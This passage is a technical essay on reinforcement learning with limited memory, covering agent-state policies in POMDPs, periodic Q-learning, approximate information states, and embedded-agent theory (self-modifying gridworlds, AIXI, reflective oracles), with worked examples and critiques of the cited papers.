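*Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2024) gives an example in which an agent benefits from letting its policy depend on the time step, but not from randomizing its actions. The agent starts on square 1 of an endless row. Each square has one correct action, which earns 1 and moves the agent one square to the right. The wrong action costs 1 and sends it back to square 1. Action 0 is correct on squares 1, 2, 4, 7, 11, 16 and so on, with the gap growing by one each time, and action 1 is correct everywhere else. The agent sees only whether its square is odd or even, and remembers nothing else.

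| Square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | odd | even | odd | even | odd | even | odd | even |
| Correct action | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

There are four stationary deterministic policies. Two of them take action 1 on odd squares, so they fail on square 1 for ever and earn $-1/(1-\gamma)$, the worst possible return. A policy that takes 0 on odd squares and 1 on even ones gets square 1 right and square 2 wrong, and then starts again. Its return is $1/(1+\gamma)$, or about 0.53 at $\gamma=0.9$. The remaining policy always takes action 0. It succeeds on squares 1 and 2, fails on square 3 and repeats, so every three steps bring rewards of 1, 1 and $-1$. Adding up the cycles gives

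$$\frac{1+\gamma-\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^3}=\frac{1.09}{0.271}\approx4.02.$$

If the policy can depend on the step number, the agent can play the correct sequence 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and so on without looking at the squares, because it starts on a known square and nothing in this world is random. It earns 1 at every step, for a return of $1/(1-\gamma)=10$. Randomising barely helps a stationary policy here. Sinha and colleagues simulated every combination of action probabilities in steps of 0.01 and found a negligible difference from 4.02.

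Someone who thinks the state can always be enlarged can correctly object that a clock is a kind of memory, and that the winning policy is stationary if the agent state includes the step number. But this clock has to count without limit, and the agent also needs a list of the correct actions or a formula for them. The agent needs the clock because the theorem about MDPs, which guarantees that an agent can do without one, doesn't apply when the agent's memory lacks the Markov property.

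### When the best stationary policy is random

For the value of randomising, Sinha and Mahajan use an environment with three states, 0, 1 and 2, and an agent that observes nothing. It starts in state 0. Action 0 earns $-1$, 0 or 2, depending on the state, and action 1 earns $-0.5$ in all of them. The actions also lead to different next states. A stationary policy is then a single number $p$, the probability of action 1. Its return is the entry for the starting state of

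$$(I-\gamma P_p)^{-1}r_p,$$

where $P_p$ and $r_p$ are the transition probabilities and expected rewards after averaging over the two actions with weights $1-p$ and $p$. At $p=1$ the agent earns $-0.5$ for ever, which comes to $-5$ at $\gamma=0.9$. When Sinha and Mahajan plot the return for every $p$, the peak is at about 0.39, so both deterministic policies are worse than a biased coin.

This does not contradict the argument that randomising never helps an agent with perfect recall. In that argument, a random policy's return was a weighted average of the returns of deterministic policies, so it could not exceed the best of them. Here the return depends on $p$ through a matrix inverse, because the agent randomises with the same probability $p$ at every step and each random choice changes the state in which it makes the next one.

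The two-state example is small enough to follow this by hand. Suppose the agent takes one of the actions, say A, with probability $p$. After its first step, it is in the state where A works with probability $1-p$. The more it favours A, the more time it spends where A fails. Its expected reward at each later step is $-(2p-1)^2r$, and its return at $\gamma=0.9$ is

$$-9(2p-1)^2\,r.$$

This is 0 at $p=1/2$ and $-9r$ at either end. The square appears because the same $p$ determines both where the agent is and what it does there. (The absent-minded driver, a puzzle about a driver who cannot tell two exits apart, has the same feature.)

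### A team with one member

In a seminar talk also called *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, Mahajan (2025) explains this by treating the agent at each time step as a separate decision-maker. An agent with perfect recall knows at step 6 everything it knew at step 5, but one with limited memory may have forgotten some of it. The limited-memory agent at steps 5 and 6 is therefore more like two colleagues who want the same reward but can share only some of what they know.

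Mahajan therefore classifies finding the best policy as a problem in decentralised control, the theory of teams whose members share a goal but not their information. The members must agree on their rules in advance because the best rule for one depends on what the others will do. This still applies when the members are the same robot at different times.

This is also why a Bellman equation on $z$ is not valid in general. If the corridor robot acts only on its current observation and always turns left, its expected reward after a left signal is 1. A Bellman equation would calculate this from the value of the next agent state, "corridor". But "corridor" follows a right signal just as often, so its value is 1/2, and the equation gives 1/2 instead of 1. The equation works only if the next agent state keeps all the information the current one has about future rewards.

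### The designer's dynamic program

Someone outside the team can still use dynamic programming. Imagine a designer who picks the rules $\pi_1,\pi_2,\dots$ before the run and sees nothing while it happens. The designer does not know the environment state or the contents of the robot's memory, but can calculate the probability $\xi_t(w,z)$ of each combination. If the robot uses rule $\pi_t$ at step $t$, the next distribution is

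$$\xi_{t+1}(w',z')=\sum_{w,z,a,o}\xi_t(w,z)\,\pi_t(a\mid z)\,\alpha(w'\mid w,a)\,\beta(o\mid w')\,\mathbf 1[z'=\varphi(z,a,o)],$$

where the last factor is 1 if the update rule produces $z'$ and 0 otherwise. This is the joint process of environment and memory, averaged over everything the designer cannot see. The distribution $\xi$ contains all that the designer needs for predicting future rewards, so it serves as the state of a new decision problem in which each "action" is a complete rule from memory values to actions:

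$$V(\xi)=\max_{\pi}\bigl\{r(\xi,\pi)+\gamma V(\xi')\bigr\}.$$

Here $r(\xi,\pi)$ is the expected reward at this step and $\xi'$ is the next distribution. The change from $\xi$ to $\xi'$ is deterministic, so the designer can solve the equation, start from the known $\xi_1$, and write out the best rule for each step. The robot never has to know $\xi$. Sinha and Mahajan trace the idea to Witsenhausen (1973) and present it in the form Mahajan developed in a 2008 doctoral thesis.

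In a sense the enlarging view is right here, because the designer's problem has a Markov state. But it is the designer who uses that state, to find rules written for the robot's small memory, and these rules usually change from step to step.

The designer never needs a random rule. Suppose the rules for all steps but one are fixed. Each run passes through the remaining step once, so the expected return is a weighted average over the actions that its rule might choose. For each memory value, some single action does at least as well as the mixture, so the designer can remove the randomness one step at a time. Sinha and Mahajan prove this by showing that the quantity being maximized is convex in $\pi$, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the set of rules, where the rules are deterministic. As far as they know, the result is new. The argument fails for stationary policies because changing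 the rule at one step changes it at every other step too, so randomness can help an agent whose rule cannot vary with time.

In his talk, Mahajan solves a small case in which an agent must decide which of two hypotheses is true. The first has a prior probability of 0.7. Each reading from a sensor is correct 70% of the time if the first hypothesis is true and 80% of the time if the second is. The agent can declare either hypothesis or take another reading for a penalty of 0.01, but it remembers only the latest reading. A correct declaration gives a reward of 1 if the first hypothesis is true and 2 if the second is, and a wrong one loses the same amount. The discount factor is 0.95.

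The designer can choose from nine deterministic rules at each step, and the best sequence alternates between two of them. At odd steps, the agent declares the first hypothesis if the reading favours it and otherwise continues. At even steps, it does the same for the second hypothesis.

| Policy on the latest reading | Expected return |
|---|---|
| Best stationary deterministic policy | 0.64 |
| Best stationary random policy | 0.65 |
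| Best time-varying policy | 0.81 |

The clock helps because the agent can use it to infer readings it has forgotten. The agent reaches step 2 only if its first reading favoured the second hypothesis. If the reading at step 2 also favours that hypothesis, the agent can tell from the step number that it has seen two such readings in a row, without having stored the first. The stationary agent cannot tell a second reading from a first. Under its best policy, it declares the first hypothesis whenever the reading favours it. When the reading favours the second, it declares the second with probability 0.72 and looks again with probability 0.28.

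The designer's method does not scale far beyond problems of this size. Ten memory values and four actions already give $4^{10}$ rules, about a million, to consider at each step. The designer's state is also a distribution over every combination of environment state and memory. The designer needs to know the model too, as an agent does to compute a belief state.

### Finite-state controllers

If nobody can solve the designer's problem, an easier option is to search among stationary policies. When an agent's memory takes finitely many values, the memory, its update rule and the policy together form a finite-state controller. The corridor robot with one remembered bit is an example.

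Working out what a given controller earns is easy, at least for someone who knows the model. The environment state and agent state form a Markov process together, so the return from each pair satisfies

$$V(w,z)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid z)\Bigl[r(w,a)+\gamma\sum_{w',z'}\Pr(w',z'\mid w,z,a)\,V(w',z')\Bigr].$$

This is a system of linear equations with one unknown for each pair. Sinha and Mahajan find the formula in Platzman's 1977 thesis and list four later authors who rediscovered it.

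Finding the best controller is hard because the number of possible controllers grows quickly with memory. With two memory values, four observations and two actions, there are 65,536 update rules and four deterministic policies for each, or 262,144 controllers. With four memory values there are about $3\times10^{20}$. A practical method starts with a random policy and adjusts its probabilities to increase the return. This can stop at a policy that no small change would improve, even though a very different policy would earn a higher return.

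An agent learning from experience cannot use the formula directly because it cannot see $w$. Actor-critic algorithms instead learn value estimates that depend only on $z$ while they adjust the policy. They can learn random policies, but Sinha and Mahajan point out that the estimates no longer give the true direction of improvement, and that the algorithms lose the guarantee they have in an MDP of reaching at least a local optimum.

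### How much an imperfect memory can cost

A memory that isn't an information state may still come close to being one. Suppose the engineer writes down an ordinary MDP whose states are the memory values, with a guessed reward $\hat r(z,a)$ and guessed transition probabilities $\hat P(z'\mid z,a)$, and gives the agent the policy that would be optimal if the guesses were right. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error in the expected reward over all histories and actions. Let $\delta$ be the largest distance between the guessed distribution of the next memory value and the true one. Sinha and Mahajan call such a memory, together with the guessed model, an approximate information state, and give a bound on the loss from using it:

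$$J_{\text{history}}-J\le\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\bigl[\varepsilon+\gamma\,\delta\,\rho(\hat V)\bigr].$$

The factor $\rho(\hat V)$ depends on how much the values in the guessed model vary, since mispredicting the next memory value does little harm if all memory values are worth about the same. When $\delta$ is a total variation distance, $\rho(\hat V)$ is half the difference between the largest and smallest values.

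For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, values lie between 0 and 10, so $\rho(\hat V)$ is at most 5. If both errors are 0.01, the loss is at most

$$\frac{2}{0.1}\bigl[0.01+0.9\times0.01\times5\bigr]=20\times0.055=1.1,$$

out of a largest possible return of 10. (Sinha and Mahajan measure total variation on a scale from 0 to 2. On the other common scale, from 0 to 1, an error of 0.01 is twice as large and the bound becomes 2.0.)

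This is a strong kind of guarantee, because the comparison is with the best policy on the full history and not just with the best policy on the same memory. It weakens quickly as the agent looks further ahead, though. At $\gamma=0.99$, the same two errors give

$$200\times\bigl[0.01+0.99\times0.01\times50\bigr]=101,$$

when no policy can earn more than 100. An agent with a long horizon would need much smaller errors before the bound told its designer anything.

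The bound can also be far too pessimistic. The corridor robot with one bit earns the full reward although it cannot predict when the junction will come. Whatever probability the guessed model gives for the junction coming next, its error at some step is at least 1 on the scale from 0 to 2. So although a small bound is reassuring, a large one is not evidence that the memory is inadequate. The two errors are still useful because a designer can train a network to reduce them, as Sinha and Mahajan suggest.

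### What Q-learning converges to

Many learning agents do not search over policies at all. Q-learning, one of the field's standard algorithms, keeps a table of estimates $Q(z,a)$ of the return that follows action $a$ in agent state $z$. After each step it moves one entry towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best-looking next action:

$$Q(z_t,a_t)\leftarrow Q(z_t,a_t)+\eta\,\bigl[r_t+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(z_{t+1},a')-Q(z_t,a_t)\bigr],$$

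where $\eta$ is a step size that shrinks over time. The learner explores with some behaviour policy $\mu$, and afterwards uses the policy that picks the highest entry for each $z$. If $z$ is the state of an MDP, the table converges to the true optimal values whatever $\mu$ is, as long as the learner keeps trying every action in every state.

Sinha and colleagues prove that the table still converges when $z$ lacks the Markov property, provided that $\mu$ stays fixed and the joint process of environment and agent settles into a long-run pattern. But it converges to the optimal values of a different MDP. Let $\zeta_\mu(w\mid z)$ be the long-run probability that the environment is in state $w$ when the agent state is $z$ and the agent follows $\mu$. The rewards and transitions of this MDP are averages with those weights:

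$$r_\mu(z,a)=\sum_w\zeta_\mu(w\mid z)\,r(w,a),\qquad P_\mu(z'\mid z,a)=\sum_w\zeta_\mu(w\mid z)\Pr(z'\mid w,z,a).$$

The behaviour policy matters because it affects where the agent tends to be when its memory is $z$. With an information state, this would make no difference to the predictions. With a cruder memory, an action looks good if it suits the situations the learner's exploration has led it into.

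This goes badly wrong in the two-state example. Suppose a learner without memory explores by taking A with probability 0.8. It then spends 80% of its time in the state where A fails and B works. A's average reward is $-0.6r$ and B's is $0.6r$, so B has the higher value in the table, with an estimated return of $0.6r/(1-0.9)=6r$. But an agent that always takes B gets stuck where B fails, and its average return is $-9r$. If the learner had explored mostly with B, it would have concluded that A was better, with the same result.

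The same problem arose when Sinha and colleagues ran Q-learning in an environment with six states, two observations and two actions, where the agent remembered only its current observation. They tried three behaviour policies, with 25 runs for each, at $\gamma=0.9$. The learned policies earned 0, 1.064 and 2.633. The last figure is the best that any stationary deterministic policy can achieve, so whether Q-learning found the optimum within that class depended on how the agent explored.

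Even at its best, ordinary Q-learning learns a deterministic stationary policy, the weakest of the classes. One remedy is to reward the learner for keeping its choices random. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2025), in *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs*, show that Q-learning with such a bonus also converges and that the policy it learns is typically random, which they regard as a big advantage over the ordinary version. With the most common form of bonus, the probability of each action is proportional to $\exp(\beta Q(z,a))$, where a smaller $\beta$ means more randomness.

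A bonus for randomness limits the damage in the two-state example. The table's two entries differ by $1.2r$, so with $r=1$ and $\beta=1$ the learner takes B with probability 0.77 instead of 1, and its return is about $-2.6$ instead of $-9$. But the table still favours the wrong action, because the values it converges to still depend on the behaviour policy. The agent does better only because it follows the table less closely. The bonus is not a method for finding the best mixture, such as the 0.39 in the three-state environment.

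### Periodic policies

The other remedy is to give the agent a small clock so it can cycle through $L$ rules, because it cannot store a separate rule for every step of an endless run. To learn such a periodic policy, Sinha and colleagues give the agent $L$ tables. At each step the agent updates only the table whose turn it is, using the next table in the cycle to estimate the value of what follows.

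For the endless row of squares, a search through all deterministic policies with periods from 1 to 10 found returns that rise and fall as the period increases. The number of situations the agent can distinguish depends on whether the period is odd or even. With an even period, the clock already implies whether the square is odd or even until the agent makes its first mistake, so the observation adds nothing before then. With an odd period, the clock and the observation together distinguish twice as many positions as the clock alone.

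| Period | Positions told apart | Best return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4.022 |
| 2 | 2 | 4.022 |
| 3 | 6 | 7.479 |
| 4 | 4 | 6.184 |
| 5 | 10 | 8.810 |
| 6 | 6 | 7.479 |
| 7 | 14 | 9.340 |
| 8 | 8 | 8.488 |
| 9 | 18 | 9.607 |
| 10 | 10 | 8.810 |

A longer period is therefore safe only if it is a multiple of the old one, so that the agent can repeat the shorter cycle. No policy with a finite period reaches 10, because the correct sequence of actions never repeats.

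Periodic policies also helped in the six-state environment. The best policy with period 2 earns 6.793, against 2.633 for the best stationary one, and periodic Q-learning found it with one of the three behaviour policies that Sinha and colleagues tried. With the other two it earned 1.064 and 0.532, less than ordinary Q-learning earned with a well-chosen behaviour policy. The successful behaviour policy was itself periodic. After each observation, it switched between taking action 0 with probability 0.2 and with probability 0.8. When the behaviour policy always chose evenly between the two actions, the learner had no basis for treating odd and even steps differently, and the result was the same as without the clock. There is no general method yet for choosing a behaviour policy, and longer periods make a good one harder to find. Longer periods also need more data, because the learner updates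 each table only once every $L$ steps.

Sinha and colleagues also try a periodic policy in the T-maze. A clock did not help the original corridor robot, because it reached the junction at the same step whichever signal it saw. Their robot can stand still, so it can set off at once after a left signal and wait one step after a right signal. If it then walks without stopping, it arrives at an odd step in one case and an even step in the other, and it can use a clock with a period of 2 to choose the correct turn. They use a period of 3, but 2 is enough because all their corridors have an even number of cells. The robot stores the signal in its position relative to the clock, much as the robot in the wide corridor stored it by staying next to a wall.

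They take this as proof that changing the rule over time is fundamentally different from adding memory, because they think a stationary policy that looks back over a fixed number of steps would need a window longer than the corridor. A window of past observations would have to be that long, but their window also includes the robot's own actions, and two of those are enough for a corridor of any length. The robot can walk steadily after a left signal and pause before every step after a right signal. Its last two actions then show which gait it is using, so it can keep that gait until the junction and turn in the matching direction.

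## The view that an agent inside its world cannot hold the full state

The corridor robot has one bit of memory, but its engineer could have given it a billion. On the view that an agent inside its world cannot hold the full state, no amount of memory would be enough. The robot's memory is part of the world, so the full state includes the contents of that memory along with everything else. To hold the full state, the robot would have to fit a description of the whole world into one part of it.

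An agent in this position is called an embedded agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea from Demski and Garrabrant (2019). The usual agent in reinforcement learning is more like someone playing a video game, a comparison that *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) also uses. The player watches the screen and presses buttons. She could in principle know the game's entire code, nothing in the game can change her brain, and she can treat the game as a function from button presses to pictures.

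An embedded agent has none of these advantages. It is smaller than its world, so its model has to leave things out. It consists of parts that the world can damage or change. Its reasoning is also an event in the world, so it can't treat the world as a function that runs only when given its input. More memory would help only with the first of these problems. *Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents* (Miles, 2021) lists conditions that reinforcement learning needs in order to apply fully, including that nothing destroys the agent, alters its sensors or changes its learning algorithm.

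### Counting states

An agent with $n$ bits of memory has $2^n$ possible memory values, and a world with $m$ bits has $2^m$ possible states. If $m$ is larger than $n$, some memory value must correspond to more than one world state, and the average is $2^{m-n}$ states per value. An embedded agent's memory is part of its world, so $m$ is larger than $n$ if the world contains even one bit outside that memory. For example, a robot with 10 bits of memory in a world with 3 other bits has 1,024 memory values for 8,192 world states, or eight states per value. Giving the robot 1,000 bits doesn't help, because the world then has 1,003 bits and there are still eight states per value.

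This argument is incomplete because it counts states that may never occur. If the robot always keeps an accurate copy of the 3 outside bits in its memory, then only one of the eight outside states is possible for each memory value, and the robot does know the full state. The argument holds only if the world outside the robot can vary in more ways than its memory can record. That is surely true of a real robot, but it depends on the robot's surroundings and does not follow from embeddedness alone.

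The argument also does not stop an agent from knowing its own program. A program can obtain its own source code, a result that Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) take from Kleene in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*. A self-description therefore does not require an endless series of descriptions of descriptions.

More importantly, the counting argument rules out only a complete copy of the world, which an agent rarely needs. If the corridor's walls were covered with a million tiles, each black or white at random, the world would have a million more bits. The robot couldn't store them, but it would still earn the full reward of 1 by storing the single bit that records the signal.

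In other worlds the shortage does matter. Suppose the robot sees a random 12-bit code at the start, must enter it at the far end, and cannot write on the walls. Its 10 bits of memory can hold only 1,024 different values, so it can enter the right code for at most 1,024 of the 4,096 possibilities, or a quarter of the time. An agent's size therefore limits its performance when its tasks are more like the code than the tiles. The big world hypothesis, which Javed and Sutton proposed in 2024, in effect assumes that they are. It holds that an agent may be too small to learn the best fixed solution and should instead keep adjusting an approximate one.

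### Building the agent out of the world

Researchers who study small agents in big worlds usually set the agent's limits by hand, for example by restricting its storage or computing time. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) object that such limits can be arbitrary and take away the benefits of a larger agent. They instead derive the limit from the agent's position inside the world.

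Their world is an infinite collection of cells, each holding one of a finite set of symbols, with all but finitely many cells blank. A fixed rule determines the cells' next contents from their current ones. The rule must be universal, meaning that the world can carry out any computation, and local, meaning that each cell's next symbol depends only on a few cells around it. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. A cell's colour two steps ahead depends on a square of 25 current cells, and its colour ten steps ahead depends on a square of 441.

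The agent is a pattern in this grid. One finite group of cells, $\Theta$, holds its internal state, a second group $X$ holds its input, and a third, $Y$, its output. With $\theta$ and $x$ for the contents of the first two groups, the agent computes

$$y=\pi(x;\theta),\qquad \theta'=u(x;\theta).$$

Lewandowski and colleagues read $\theta$ as the parameters of a network and $u$ as its learning rule. The grid's rule carries out both functions, so the agent doesn't run on a computer outside the grid.

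They then prove that this agent faces a POMDP when, for some number of steps $k$, the outside cells that can affect $\Theta$ within $k$ steps are exactly the input cells $X$. The world can then reach the agent's memory only through its input. The whole grid is the hidden environment state, the contents of $X$ are the observations and the contents of $Y$ are the actions. The condition is demanding. In the Game of Life, a stray pattern that drifted into the memory cells from a side without input cells would violate it. The theorem therefore covers agents that are smaller than their world, but only if the world cannot change their memory except through their input.

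The capacity bound follows directly. The agent has finitely many cells, so its memory has finitely many settings, and there are patterns of behaviour that it cannot produce. If its input never changes, it must eventually return to an earlier setting and repeat itself. The endless row of squares, where the sequence of correct actions never repeats, is a task that no such agent can perform perfectly for ever. (Lewandowski and colleagues use $|\Theta|$ both for the number of cells and for the number of settings. These differ, since ten black or white cells have 1,024 settings, but both are finite.)

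### Interactivity

Lewandowski and colleagues also want a goal for which a bigger agent always does better and no agent can afford to stop learning. Their candidate is interactivity. Let $K(b)$ be the length of the shortest program that prints a sequence $b$, and $K(b\mid c)$ the length of the shortest one that prints it when given $c$. Interactivity over the next $T$ steps is

$$K(\text{future})-K(\text{future}\mid\text{past}),$$

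where both terms refer to the agent's own inputs and outputs.

An agent that repeats one action forever has a simple future, so both terms are small. If it instead chooses each of its next 1,000 actions by coin toss, both terms are about 1,000 bits and cancel. A high score requires a future that is complicated but predictable from the past. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that, ignoring constants, the highest possible score lies between a fixed fraction of the agent's capacity and its full capacity. An agent with more memory can therefore score higher, but any fixed amount of memory limits its score.

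They describe the link between this quantity and adaptive behaviour as a speculative thesis. A robot that recites a random string of 1,000 bits over and over gives a reason to doubt it. Printing the next 1,000 bits from nothing takes a program of about 1,000 bits, but printing them given the past takes only a short one. The robot therefore scores close to the maximum for a memory of that size while adapting to nothing. The proof that an agent loses by ceasing to learn doesn't exclude this case, because "learning" there means any change of internal state, including the corridor robot setting its bit.

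No program can compute $K$ in general, so the experiments use prediction errors instead, which are harder for the reciting robot to exploit. A predictor learns to forecast a discounted sum of the agent's own future actions. Two copies of the predictor, one frozen and the other still learning, are then tested on the same planned actions. The agent's score is the frozen copy's total squared error minus the learning copy's. Once a predictor has learned the reciting robot's cycle, neither copy makes errors and the score is zero. To keep its score above zero, the agent must keep behaving in ways that its predictor can learn but has not learned yet.

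In the experiments there is no outside world. The agent sees only its last action, a vector of 1,000 numbers, and plans 10 steps ahead. Its policy is a network of up to four layers, either linear or with ReLU units, which make a network nonlinear. The ReLU networks failed to sustain their score and produced actions with no predictable pattern. The deep linear networks sustained theirs by producing a slowly changing wave. A linear predictor that kept learning could follow this wave throughout, but a frozen one could follow it only briefly. Making the linear networks wider raised the score slightly, and making them deeper raised it a lot.

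These experiments are weak evidence that nonlinear networks are worse at continual learning. Training has to pass corrections back through four layers at each of 10 steps, an effective depth of 40, and Lewandowski and colleagues say that instability at this depth could partly explain the difference. Their predictor was also linear, which may have favoured linear policies. Because the experiments include no outside world, they measure how long a network can keep producing behaviour that its own predictor has not yet learned, not what an agent loses by being unable to store its surroundings.

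### When the state includes the whole program

The rule of the grid takes the current contents of all cells and gives their next contents. It has no separate input for an action, because the output cells are part of the grid and follow the same rule. This is the converse of the size problem. If somebody does write down the full state, including the environment, the agent's memory and its entire program, the rule leaves no action for the agent to choose.

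Formally, nothing is. If the state $x$ includes the program that produces the action, the state alone determines the probabilities of what happens next, and the closed system is a Markov chain. The Bellman equation loses its maximum:

$$V(x)=r(x)+\gamma\sum_{x'}P(x'\mid x)\,V(x').$$

Values still exist. In the corridor, a state that contains a robot programmed to follow the signal is worth 1, and a state that contains one programmed to turn the other way is worth 0. But there is only one way for each state to continue, so the theorem about optimal policies has no alternatives to compare. (The problem doesn't arise if only the learned parameters are in the state, since the rule that turns them into actions stays outside.)

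Adding everything to the state secures the Markov property but leaves no decision for the state to inform. Miles counts the resulting closed system as an advantage because researchers can then apply the mathematical tools for Markov chains. That is reasonable for an engineer who wants to predict what a robot will do, but it doesn't help the robot choose an action.

One response is to move the choice to the beginning. Orseau and Ring proposed several degrees of embeddedness in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012). In the most extreme, as Wyeth and Hutter describe it, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. In such a world one can still ask which bits should be on the tape at the start. If $w_0$ is the rest of the world and programs may have at most $\ell$ bits, the best initial program is

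$$p^*=\arg\max_{|p|\le\ell}V(w_0,p).$$

For $\ell=20$ there are about 2.1 million candidate programs. Each program's value accounts for everything that later happens to it, including damage and rewriting of its code. Slowness also lowers a program's value, because the world keeps changing while the program computes.

But whoever writes the initial bits now makes the choice, much like the designer who picks all the robot's rules before the run. That person stands outside the world, as the agent did in the ordinary model. Wyeth and Hutter instead doubt that the extreme model is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little, though they accept that it seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness.

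### When the world can rewrite the agent

Miles takes an intermediate position. In his model, an agent consists of a set of sensors, a set of actions, and a "brain", which is a function that takes rewards and perceptions and returns an action and a new brain. The world's transition function takes the state and the agents and returns a new state and a new list of agents. It can therefore add or destroy an agent, or change its sensors, actions or learning rule. At each step, the agent first updates its own brain, and then the world may alter the result.

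His first test is a 10 by 10 grid with a goal that gives a reward of 1, after which the agent returns to the start. One square contains whisky. Stepping on it permanently sets the agent's exploration rate to 0.9, so the agent acts at random nine times out of ten. An ordinary Q-learning agent cannot predict this change and steps on the whisky square.

Miles compares it with an algorithm called just-copy-it. When this agent finds a square that would modify it, it creates a clone that uses plain Q-learning, sends the clone onto the square and watches for 1,000 steps. It accepts the modification only if the clone earns more reward on average than the original agent did. Over 20,000 steps, just-copy-it did much better than Q-learning, although it earned almost no reward while it waited. In one run it drank the whisky because the clone had been lucky.

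Two more modifications show what kind of damage a learner can recover from. Miles added "java", which sets the exploration rate back to 0.05, and Q-learning learned to drink it and then avoid the whisky. It could still learn after drinking whisky because the whisky had changed its behaviour but not its table of values. Miles then added "soap", which erases the table. Q-learning could not learn to avoid soap because it stores what it learns in that table. Just-copy-it did avoid soap, since only the clone lost its memory.

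In a larger test of 500,000 steps, an agent sorted files on a simulated computer that also contained three executable files. One gave the agent a faster sorting method, another removed its ability to sort, and the third erased its table. Just-copy-it ran the file that sped up sorting and avoided the other two. A Q-learning agent that could run files lost its ability to sort and earned no reward.

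These are toy results, and Miles gives the winning algorithm considerable help by providing sensors that detect which squares or files will modify it and actions that create and delete clones. The algorithm would fail against a modification that did harm only after a million steps, or against soap that also erased the memory of onlookers. It even rejected a camera with a wider view, because the table became too large for the clone to learn within the test period.

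The soap example still identifies a problem that a larger memory would not solve. A modeller could include soap in the agent's memory update rule, as an unusual observation that causes erasure, and the process would remain Markov, but the agent would still have nowhere to store what it learned about soap without risk of erasure.

Miles's model also permits worlds that make no sense. If one agent's sensor returns the output of a second agent's sensor, which returns the output of the first, nothing determines what either sensor reports. The same circularity arises when agents try to predict each other, and it causes trouble even for an agent with unlimited memory.

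### Why AIXI is outside its own class of worlds

AIXI is an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. It remembers its full history and considers every environment that a program could simulate (more exactly, every one whose probabilities a program can approximate from below). It gives simpler environments more weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program gets about 1,000 times the weight of one with a 20-bit program. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

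No program can carry out this calculation exactly, because it would have to deal with all programs, including those that never finish. So no program can exactly simulate AIXI or, in general, a world that contains AIXI or something equally powerful. Such a world is missing from AIXI's list of hypotheses, which gives it a weight of zero, and under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise a weight of zero. The counting argument does not apply here, because AIXI has unlimited memory.

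Meulemans and colleagues explain why trying to repair the list by adding the missing worlds leads to a regress when two agents try to predict each other. If the first agent adds the second's policy to its list, its beliefs change, and its own best policy may also change. The second agent must then add that new policy to its list, which may change its best policy, and so on. The agents need a list that already contains the best policies for agents who use that list. Researchers call finding such a list the grain of truth problem, because each agent must give the truth a nonzero probability. If it does, a Bayesian agent's predictions converge to the correct ones.

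This is possible for small lists. Leike and colleagues give the example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3/4 and mutual defection 1/4, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player 0. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some fixed round, or until someone defects, and will defect from then on. The best reply is a policy of the same form, so the list contains it. If the list also includes "tit for tat", which copies the other player's last move, it no longer contains the best reply.

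Wyeth and Hutter tested a more direct way of putting AIXI into its own world. Their "joint AIXI" treats its actions like its observations, as part of one sequence that some program might be producing. This weakens its ability to learn. In the simplest world they consider, each observation repeats the action before it. Ordinary AIXI learns this quickly, but they prove that for some sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI gives to the observations it receives shrinks to zero.

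The failure may never happen in practice, because the proof lets an adversary pick the actions, and joint AIXI might not pick the same ones. Wyeth and Hutter also show that a simple rescaling of the probabilities lets the agent learn any deterministic world that a program can simulate. It is an open question whether this result extends to worlds with chance in them.

### Reflective oracles

The most complete answer to the circle uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs which may consult the same device. A question consists of a program $T$, an input and a number $p$, and it asks whether $T$ prints 1 with probability greater than $p$. If the true probability is $q$, the oracle must answer

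- "yes" if $p<q$,
- "no" if $p>q$,
- either, at random if necessary, if $p=q$.

(If $T$ might never print anything, the oracle may assign the missing probability to either output.)

The oracle avoids the paradox because it is allowed to answer at random. Take a program that queries the oracle about whether it will print 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then does the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle always answers "yes", the program always prints 0, and if it always answers "no", the program always prints 1, so both answers are wrong. Now let the oracle answer "yes" with probability $h$, so that the program prints 1 with probability $1-h$. If $1-h$ is above 1/2, the oracle must always answer "yes", but then $1-h$ is 0. If $1-h$ is below 1/2, the oracle must always answer "no", but then $1-h$ is 1. The only consistent value is $h=1/2$, because the program then prints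 1 with probability exactly 1/2, where the oracle may give either answer.

Leike and colleagues give AIXI a new list of every environment that a program with access to the oracle can simulate. They prove that the agent's own weighted average over this list is also on the list, and that programs with the oracle can compute the best policies. When several such agents share a world, each of them can therefore consider that world. They also show that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the oracle's answers, though it cannot determine how close it has come. Wyeth and Hutter point out that nobody has proved this for the original AIXI, so in this respect the embedded version is easier to approximate.

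Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, write that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution to the original problem, in which the players know the game but not each other's strategies. Leike and Taylor co-wrote both papers. The new paper supplies that proof, extends the oracle to more than two symbols, and covers agents that don't know the game. If these agents repeatedly pick a possible world at random according to their beliefs and act as if it were the true one, then for any margin, however small, the probability that each agent's policy is within that margin of the best reply to the others tends to 1.

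This answers the objection from self-reference but does not solve the other two problems of embeddedness. The agent still remembers its whole history and has unlimited computing power, which Wyeth and Hutter call the serious limitation of the approach. It could believe in a world that contains its equals, but its policy remains a fixed function from histories to actions that nothing in the world can overwrite.

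### Predicting one's own actions
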